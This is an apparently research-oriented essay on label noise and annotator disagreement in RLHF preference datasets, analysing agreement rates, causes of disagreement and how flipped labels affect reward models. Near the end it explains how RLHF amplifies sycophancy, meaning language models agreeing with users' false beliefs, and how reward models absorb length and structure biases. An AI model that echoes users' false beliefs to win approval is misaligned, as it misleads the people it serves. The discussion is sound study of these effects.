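Published agreement rates between annotators mostly lie between 60% and 80%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6 ± 1.5% among the labellers who compared responses for OpenAI's instruction-following models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives three figures for responses from the same round of data collection, because its annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately and then, for comparison, gave one overall preference. The ranges in the table follow from the limits above.

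| Annotators and task | Agreement rate A | Possible E(p) | Possible Var(p) + (1 − E(p))² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 72% | 0.72–0.83 | 0.03–0.14 |
| OpenAI, instruction following | 72.6% | 0.73–0.84 | 0.03–0.14 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | 0.69–0.81 | 0.04–0.16 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | 0.67–0.79 | 0.05–0.17 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 0.62–0.74 | 0.07–0.19 |
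| *PrivacyAlign*, overall preference | 78.1% | 0.78–0.87 | 0.02–0.11 |

The last row is approximate. *PrivacyAlign* reports a kappa of 0.606 for preferences, which implies a chance agreement of about 44%, so its annotators probably had more than two options. In *Safe RLHF*, asking about one quality at a time raised agreement by five to seven points, which shows that agreement depends on the question as well as the responses.

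The published numbers for the summary dataset allow a rough guess at the distribution of p. On comparisons with enough labels, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that a single labeller matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time and the majority of three labellers matched it 77% of the time. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, the majority would also have matched 72% of the time, because a majority vote on an evenly split pair is as random as a single label. The majority would have matched 78% of the time if p were the same for every pair, and about 75% if p were spread smoothly. The observed 77% is closest to the case of equal p, which suggests that E(p) is around 0.8 and Var(p) is low.

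This guess assumes that researchers choose as labellers do, and other agreement rates in the paper have margins of two to four points. The crowd's split certainly varied somewhat, since agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Still, the gain from voting is hard to reconcile with a dataset made only of clear pairs and coin flips.

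*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, reports the 63% agreement rate usually quoted for the dataset. This is the rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so two crowdworkers might agree more or less often. In the extreme case, the crowd could be unanimous on every pair and differ from the researchers on 37% of them. The comparison also covered only about 320 test pairs, which gives a margin of error of about five points. Anthropic's researchers suspected that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Anthropic had already left out every comparison on which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference, so the dataset should contain fewer close pairs than the crowdworkers saw.

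#### Datasets with several labels per pair

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the highest published agreement, but much of it comes from the way NVIDIA processed the labels. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. Weighted kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an average that rounded to zero, and removing them raised kappa to 0.878. Together, the two filters removed about 30% of the pairs.

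Kappa calculated after such steps is little evidence of how well the crowd agreed. Any five yes-or-no labels include at least three that match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even from coin flips. HelpSteer3-Preference is larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but they don't report kappa for the raw labels, so the contribution of each is unknown.

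Zhang and colleagues worked with the unfiltered labels instead. They found a weighted kappa of 0.389 on HelpSteer2. This is lower than the 0.489 for direct comparisons, probably in part because they inferred preferences from separate ratings of the two responses. Kappa was 0.268 on MultiPref, where four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different responses on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, even without counting pairs on which every preference was slight.

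These shares limit how high the agreement rate A can be. If at least 39% of pairs with four labels show opposing choices, at most 61% can be unanimous, and A can be at most about 0.79. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.90 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five labels per pair. Ties do not weaken the bound, since a tied vote leaves fewer chances for a disagreement to appear. In MultiPref, two of the four labels on each pair come from experts, so the counts also mix two groups of annotators.

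Zhang and colleagues could make these calculations only because they had each annotator's label, which the original release of HelpSteer2 had replaced with averages. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that every preference dataset should include the individual labels. Dataset creators lose nothing by including them, and a developer cannot reconstruct a 3–1 split from a majority vote.

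*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, the largest recent source of repeated labels. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Ten labels would still leave a margin of error of up to 31 percentage points on any one prompt, but 2,582 prompts are ample for estimating a distribution. The estimate would not carry over to ordinary preference data, however. Annotators chose among four responses, and for the opening turn of each conversation the researchers had a language model write three of the four to reflect different values, in order to capture disagreement that near-identical responses would hide.

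### Noise estimates for HH-RLHF

Because HH-RLHF has one label per pair, researchers have tried to estimate its noise without repeated labels. Three estimates come from fitting a model to preference data and looking for labels that contradict it. They are from Wang, Zheng and colleagues; *RLTHF* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the pairs that most need human labels; and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025). *Elephant in the Room* (2024) provides a cleaned version of the dataset and counts the labels that changed. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, list a rate from earlier work with AI annotators. The highest estimate is in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

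| Source | Estimated noise | What the labels are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | about 25% | Average score gap from ten reward models trained on the same labels |
| *RLTHF* | 25% | A model's preference |
| *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback* | about 25% | The pattern that a noise-resistant loss fits to the dataset |
| Gao and colleagues | 28–30% | Labels from an AI annotator |
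| *Elephant in the Room* | 29% | Labels in the cleaned version |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* | 39% | A classifier's prediction for single responses |

The three estimates of 25% all depend on a model's ability to learn the majority's choices from the noisy labels, so they are not independent confirmations. If the ten reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked every pair as the crowd's majority would, the share of labels they contradict would equal 1 − E(p), and E(p) would be 0.75. In practice, the models' errors can bias the estimate in either direction. A reward model that misjudges a pair contradicts a good label, which inflates the estimate. One that has memorised a minority label agrees with it, which lowers the estimate. The ten models could have memorised such labels because they had trained on the labels they were used to check.

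Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the labels with GPT-4's choices on held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models contradicted the label most strongly, 54.4% of pairs where the average gap was near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps. The most negative gaps therefore identify labels that GPT-4 usually rejects too. This doesn't show that the crowd would reject them, because GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias.

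The figures of 28 to 30% are rates of disagreement between two sets of labels. Gao and colleagues list theirs as noise in the AI annotator's labels, presumably treating the human labels as correct, but the rate would be the same if the AI annotator's labels were treated as correct instead. The disagreement rate can overstate the crowd's error rate if the other annotator also makes mistakes. For example, if the crowd's labels are right 80% of the time, the AI annotator's are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two disagree on 29% of pairs, although only 20% of the crowd's labels are wrong. If the two tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the disagreement rate may understate the crowd's error rate.

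*Elephant in the Room* keeps 51,714 training pairs marked "same" and 20,938 marked "opposite", apparently according to whether the cleaned label matches the original. It drops another 3,604 as empty, repetitive, toxic or too vague to judge. The share of opposite labels is 38% for harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness comparisons, it is 24% when the responses came from Anthropic's earliest model, 32% when Anthropic had used a reward model to select them, and 45% when they came from models already trained with RLHF. Responses become harder to tell apart as they improve, so estimates depend on which part of HH-RLHF a researcher uses. This explains some of the spread in published figures.

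The 39% estimate is the share of HH-RLHF samples flagged by a classifier, which is different from the share of pairs with a wrong label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* used Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier's prediction contradicts it with enough confidence, and flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. HH-RLHF has about 160,800 pairs, half that number, so the samples appear to be single responses labelled good or bad. But a response that won its comparison may be poor, and one that lost may be excellent, so a classifier that sees each response alone would flag many of these labels even if every comparison were correct. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences between posts in online forums, the same method flagged 47.77%, close to what one would expect if the classifier could not tell winners from losers.

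*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) gives indirect evidence of label noise, but no rate. It reversed a growing share of the labels in several datasets and trained reward models on the results. The models' predicted probabilities collapsed toward 0.5 sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the others, which suggests that its labels were noisier to begin with. However, the paper also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be unusually similar, and many close pairs would have the same effect even if annotators made no mistakes.

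### Which datasets come near the conditions

Lin and colleagues set no thresholds for E(p) and Var(p), so we can only judge how close a dataset comes to meeting the conditions. The filtered versions of HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference probably come closest, since NVIDIA removed the pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed. Their raw labels would be further off. OpenAI's summary comparisons probably have a fairly low Var(p), but their E(p) is about 0.8, so about one label in five goes against the majority. The overall preferences in *Safe RLHF* clearly fall short on intensity, since their E(p) cannot exceed 0.74. MultiPref probably falls short too, given how often its annotators chose opposite responses.

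HH-RLHF and PRISM cannot be checked against the conditions, because a single annotator answered each prompt. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels gives a lower bound on E(p), because no model can, on average, predict single labels more accurately than one that always picks the majority's choice. An accuracy of 70% would imply an E(p) of at least about 0.7. Accuracy does not measure Var(p), and a low accuracy could result from a poor model rather than a low E(p).

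Lin and colleagues collected repeated judgments for 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, but GPT-4 made all twelve judgments on each pair. A 12–0 result shows that GPT-4 answers consistently, but a thousand people might still split evenly. Relabelling a few hundred pairs with new annotators would show how a crowd divides today. It might not recover the original p, because about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data when the company was choosing which workers to keep, and the labels partly reflect their shared habits.

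## Finding out why annotators disagree

A developer can relabel a few hundred pairs to measure how often annotators disagree, but this doesn't show why they disagree. The same 60–40 split can arise because some annotators misread a response or because they understood it but wanted something else, and the two cases need different treatment.

### Six causes of disagreement

Some labels are simple mistakes. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who wants ideas for dates says that board games are a great idea and asks for "any others". The crowdworker chose a response that offers to invent a custom board game over one that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts this label as a clear mistake, though "others" could mean other board games. A mistake usually shows up when several new annotators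 all choose the other response, or when the original annotator does so on a second look. The developer can then correct the label.

Two responses can also be equally good or equally bad. Another HH-RLHF user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses give practical advice. The crowdworker still had to choose one, because the form had no option for "both are bad". Annotators tend to split evenly on such pairs and to mark them as ties when they can. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people called the two responses equal in 31% of direct comparisons. If both responses are good, a target of 0.5 is accurate and the developer can keep the pair. If both are bad, the pair needs a better response, because neither label would teach the reward model what a good one looks like.

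A hard pair has a right answer that annotators miss. One HelpSteer2 user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in number theory, and a response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. Few crowdworkers would notice the error. Confident wording adds to the problem, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors annotators perceive. Developers can recognise a hard pair when experts agree with one another but not with the crowd. Collecting more crowd labels won't fix the problem, so developers have to pay for experts or give annotators a way to check facts.

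On a contested pair, informed annotators want different things. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other joined in enthusiastically. Annotators usually stand by their choices on such a pair, and experts split too. The split may also follow annotators' backgrounds, but this is a weak sign that a pair is contested. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Traits such as education and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. The developer can train on the split itself or set a policy, for example on when the model should refuse.

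Annotators who share the same values can still disagree when a prompt or guideline is unclear. When a HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other imitated a command line. Developers can reduce this kind of disagreement by clarifying the request or breaking a vague question into specific ones.

Guidelines can also conflict. HH-RLHF combines pairs labelled for helpfulness with pairs labelled for harmlessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52% of jailbreaks when trained on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both. A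 developer who records the guideline behind each label can separate the labels later.

Some annotators have no settled preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, and argues that no plausible preference could produce all three scores. Annotators without a settled preference change their answers when they see the same item again. Such labels deserve little weight, and an "unsure" option would keep many of them out of the dataset.

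### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeating a pair to the same annotator separates these causes into two groups. Let q be the chance that one particular annotator chooses response A, so that p is the average of q over the crowd. Just as two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², one annotator who answers twice gives the same answer with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over the crowd gives:

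self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2Var(q)

The extra term measures lasting differences between annotators. If 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B, self-agreement is 100%. If every annotator chooses A 70% of the time, self-agreement is 58%, the same as agreement between two different annotators.

The relation also holds on average over a dataset. Suppose annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and repeat their own choices 85% of the time. Then 15 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement come from annotators' inconsistency with themselves, and 12 come from lasting differences between them. Slips, ties and unsettled preferences mostly add to the 15 points, while contested pairs, different readings of a prompt, and hard pairs on which people are confidently wrong mostly add to the 12.

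Annotators who remember their first answer will inflate self-agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items before a repeat, and repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items. They estimate that the smallest version would cost about an extra 5% of the labelling budget. Scoring individual annotators takes at least 15 to 20 repeats each, which is more than many crowdworkers would supply. In the dataset where each person labelled about 178 pairs, repeating 8% gives only 14 repeats per person. Measuring self-agreement for the whole dataset is much easier, since 500 repeats across all annotators would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

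### Studies that sort disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues examined pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators chose opposite responses and at least one preference was strong. They developed ten categories of causes for the disagreements using 100 pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each to check whether they applied the categories in the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A disagreement can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

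| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
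| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The "errors" category covers faults in the responses, and no category covers annotators' mistakes, so the coders could not have recorded them. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses. Almost any two responses differ in length, so to tell whether length causes disagreement, the coders would need to code pairs on which annotators agreed as well. The share of disagreements attributed to each cause also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, which probably explains why it has so many disputes over refusals.

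Yeh and colleagues instead started from a random sample of 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. Three members of their lab relabelled the pairs and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they preferred the rejected response on 25% of pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%. They therefore contradicted the original label on at least a third of the pairs where they preferred one response.

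They traced unreliable labels to six sources. Among pairs that the lab members disagreed on, 37% involved different thresholds for accepting a response. In one, neither response helped much with meeting people in a new city, so a strict annotator would reject both while a lenient one might find the chosen response slightly better. Different criteria, such as preferring a quick answer or a precise one, accounted for 29%, subjective questions for 28%, misinformation or irrelevance in both responses for 4%, and labelling mistakes for only 2%. Among the pairs they called bad, 39% had harmful advice in both responses, 36% had misinformation or irrelevance in both, and 25% involved different criteria.

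The 2% figure probably understates how common slips are by a wide margin, because the published shares mostly leave out the pairs where slips are easiest to see. In those pairs, the new annotators all disagree with the original label.

A developer with only one label per pair can't reliably find contested pairs by looking for small score gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a reward model gave a smaller gap to a pair that strongly divided annotators than to one that didn't. Standard reward models did so 40 to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so their gaps were often as large for divided pairs as for clear ones. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response did better, but the best reached only 65%.

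### Testing for settled preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. They propose four types of response.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
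|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large changes when the item comes up again | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a faulty task | High scores for obvious failures, or changes with the order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
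| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | Stable answers | Use for training and allow for differing values |

They suggest telling the types apart by repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing an annotator's answers on related items. For yes-or-no choices, the first three tests measure the share of answers that stay the same, and a share near 50% on repeated items suggests guessing. On a 100-point scale, they treat answers within about 15 points of each other as the same. None of these tests detects when different annotators consistently use different meanings of "helpful", such as informative or emotionally supportive.

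Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to test repetition and wording, but not order. Their repetition data come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people rated chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical response to an identical prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case they classed as a constructed preference, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

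These shares do not show how common each type is, because the analysis covers only inconsistent cases. The coders also relied on whether they could imagine a preference about the content, so they predictably classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some changes may reflect comparison with other responses. PRISM showed up to four responses to an opening prompt and two to each later prompt, so an annotator might rate a greeting lower if it appeared beside a better one.

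Ghafouri and colleagues also report that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs. If these include different responses to the same prompt, a careful annotator should score those responses differently.

To study the effect of wording, they used the harm ratings in PluriHarms. A single researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests, but annotators' ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. In four other pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful, but annotators rated it more than 15 points less harmful in 7.9% of cases. A follow-up survey found similar effects, but it had only 15 participants.

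Li and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale, but their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. Adding the two counts gives 18.7% of prompts, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some classifications, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

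The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. But PluriHarms often includes both mild and severe prompts on the same theme. An annotator who distinguishes between them gets a high ratio and is classed as less consistent than one who rates every prompt on the theme 90. The finding that inconsistent annotators are more permissive may therefore partly reflect attention to detail. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who had a high ratio, so screening annotators by background would not help.

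Both datasets contain ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, and the PluriHarms ratings are not of responses at all, which limits what they can show about preference data. Someone who gives higher slider ratings after a break may still prefer the same response, because both scores rise. Pairwise choices could therefore be more stable than ratings. But ratings are a poor guide to choices. In *Peering Through Preferences*, ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses contradicted each other in about 60% of cases. To find out how many pairwise labels are unsettled, a developer has to show annotators the same pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent labels improves a reward model.

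### What one reward model learns from a divided crowd

A reward model gives a response the same score no matter who judges it, so training has to combine the values of everyone in the crowd. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training does this with a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

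The result follows from the log loss. Raising a response's score reduces the loss as long as the model predicts fewer wins for it than it actually gets. At the lowest loss, predicted and actual wins must match for every response a:

Σ σ(score of a − score of b) = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over all the other responses b, and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response that wins most often must have the highest score.

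Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the crowd compares a beef stew, a pasta dish and a salad. The utilities in the table measure how much each group values each recipe and come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Recipe | Utility for 60% of the crowd | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
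| Stew | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Pasta | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| Salad | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

The stew has the highest average utility and beats each alternative by 60 to 40. The pasta loses to the stew but beats the salad by 90 to 10, so it wins more comparisons overall than the stew and gets the highest score. The reward model predicts that 54% of annotators would choose the pasta over the stew, but only 40% would. More labels would not change this, but removing the salad would put the stew first. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In real datasets, where most prompts have only one pair, it also depends on how the network generalises from one prompt to another.

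The Borda order matches the order by average utility if people's departures from the average are random and have the same distribution for every response. Random mistakes of this kind do not distort the ranking, but differences in values can. No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. For example, the vote is tied if half the crowd gains 3 points from a response and half loses 1, and also if half gains 1 and half loses 3, although the average effect is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

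Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that the reward model follows one group's ranking completely once that group supplies more than a certain share of the labels. With three responses, two-thirds is always enough, so the stew would have come first if its supporters had made up 70% of the crowd. Lin and Brown also show that if all annotators put safety above their other goals, the reward model ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

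### Error to remove or information to keep

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) and Yeh and colleagues argue that developers should clean unreliable labels out of preference data before training. Their case is strongest for pairs like the burglary example, where neither choice expresses a defensible preference. Yeh and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which a committee of reward models helped identify bad labels and models trained on the cleaned data did significantly better. Keeping contested pairs may not protect minorities, because a single reward model still produces one ranking.

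Zhang, Li, Siththaranjan and their colleagues treat disagreement as information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. The majority benefits slightly, while poorer students may never learn how to afford college. Removing the minority's labels as noise would make the problem harder to notice. Even random disagreement is useful, because it keeps the reward model's score gaps small on close pairs.

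Ghafouri and colleagues partly disagree with both positions. They argue that methods for representing diverse values still need answers that express values, and that a better statistical model of noise does not turn an answer that reflects no preference into one that reflects a weak preference.

The dispute is largely about how common each cause is, and the existing counts are too limited to settle it. Zhang and colleagues studied only pairs with at least one strong preference, which leaves out many ties. Yeh and colleagues relabelled a small sample of responses from much older models. Other labels can outweigh a random slip left in the data, but the remaining data cannot replace a minority's labels once the developer has deleted them. It is therefore safer to keep every original label on file and to exclude one from training only when repeat labelling, an expert or a fact-check has found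 a specific fault.

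## How much label noise harms the reward model

Checking labels is expensive, so a developer should first estimate how much the errors matter. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. Errors that favour some feature of a response, such as its length, can teach the reward model to rank responses wrongly. The overall share of wrong labels does not show how many errors are of each kind.

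### Random flips shrink score gaps

Suppose every label has the same chance ε of flipping. A label favours response A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The share of labels for A is therefore:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε at 0.2, a pair on which 90% of annotators prefer A appears in the labels as a 74% preference for A, and its ideal score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still has the higher ideal score, because under the formula any p above one half stays above one half as long as ε is below 0.5.

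| Flip rate ε | Share of labels for A when p = 0.9 | Ideal score gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |

The last column applies to close pairs. Flips multiply the gap between the majority's share of labels and an even split by 1 − 2ε, so finding the majority's choice with the same reliability takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. As ε rises, this multiple grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

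Label noise shrinks strong preferences the most. At ε = 0.2, a pair with p = 0.6 loses about 40% of its gap, and a pair with p = 0.99 loses about 70%. Even a unanimous pair has a gap of 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, no set of scores fits all the new probabilities exactly, even if the crowd follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the ranking by Borda count stays the same, because the formula changes every response's average share of wins in the same way.

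Smaller gaps matter mainly in reinforcement learning, where the developer can partly make up for them by optimising harder.

### Systematic errors can reverse the order

Suppose that 62% of careful annotators would prefer the shorter of two responses, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. If length adds one point to the apparent quality of the longer response, the gap becomes −0.5 and only 38% choose the shorter one. Collecting more labels from the same crowd would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct the bias.

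The same error rate can thus do very different amounts of damage. Suppose a crowd would agree on every pair if nobody made errors. If 20% of its labels flip at random, the majority still prefers the better response in every pair. Now suppose instead that the better response is the shorter one in 30% of pairs, and two-thirds of annotators get those pairs wrong because they favour length. The error rate is again 20%, but the majority is wrong on 30% of pairs.

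In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such tendencies in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one response had a list or similar structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. They then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Reward models trained on Skywork chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

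These two percentages come from different pairs, so comparing them does not show how much training amplified the tendency. People also liked the structured versions, and their choices matched the reward models' more often on structure than on any other feature. The results for vagueness and jargon are more worrying, because the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of those pairs.

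*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects published evidence, reports that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data. The bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers to school mathematics problems and found that an older model rewarded verbosity, while newer ones sometimes penalised it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains the amplification mathematically for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Ideal training with a reward model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β sets how strongly training optimises for the score. Suppose a language model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its responses, and the reward model scores every agreeing response half a point above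 every correction. After training, the language model agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 4.

Scores vary within each group, so the general condition for training to amplify agreement with a false belief is that the average of e^(β × score) is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections. A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can meet this condition, even if corrections score higher on average. Agreement barely increases when the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training has little to amplify.

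### Experiments with deliberate errors

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 770 million parameters on labels with known error rates of 5% to 50%. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To provide the correct labels and evaluate the results, they used a reward model with 11 billion parameters.

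Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This acceleration fits the last column of the table above. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where the labels carried no information.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: uniform flips, choices drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and choices based on scores with random errors added. They found that all three did similar harm at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three favours a particular feature of a response, so the conclusion does not extend to systematic error.

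In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted HelpSteer2 labels by replacing them with random draws from the dataset's seven-level scale, which runs from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks of pairs with a known better response. A random label is as likely to favour the better response as the worse one, so corrupting 25% of labels does roughly as much damage as flipping 12.5%.

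| Labels replaced at random | Approximate flip rate | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may be partly chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one level instead of replacing them. The RewardBench average then ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 and was highest when they moved every label. A one-level move never reverses a preference, so its lack of harm is little evidence about the effect of flips, but the spread suggests that scores can differ by three or four points between runs.

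Newer models are also vulnerable to label noise. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) flipped labels for reward models built on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A Bradley-Terry reward model's best RewardBench score fell steadily at 10% and 20% noise, and the model fell to chance at 50%. They also trained a generative reward model, which writes out criteria and a judgment before giving a score. Its best score was higher with 10% to 20% noise than with none, perhaps because mild noise disrupted superficial shortcuts. At 50% noise, its score dropped and then partly recovered. Labels flipped half the time carry no information about which response is better, so the recovery probably came from earlier training. Qwen3-8B scores 78.1% on RewardBench before any training as a reward model.

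#### Gaps shrink before accuracy falls

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and measured the effect on score gaps. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap on held-out pairs for a reward model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

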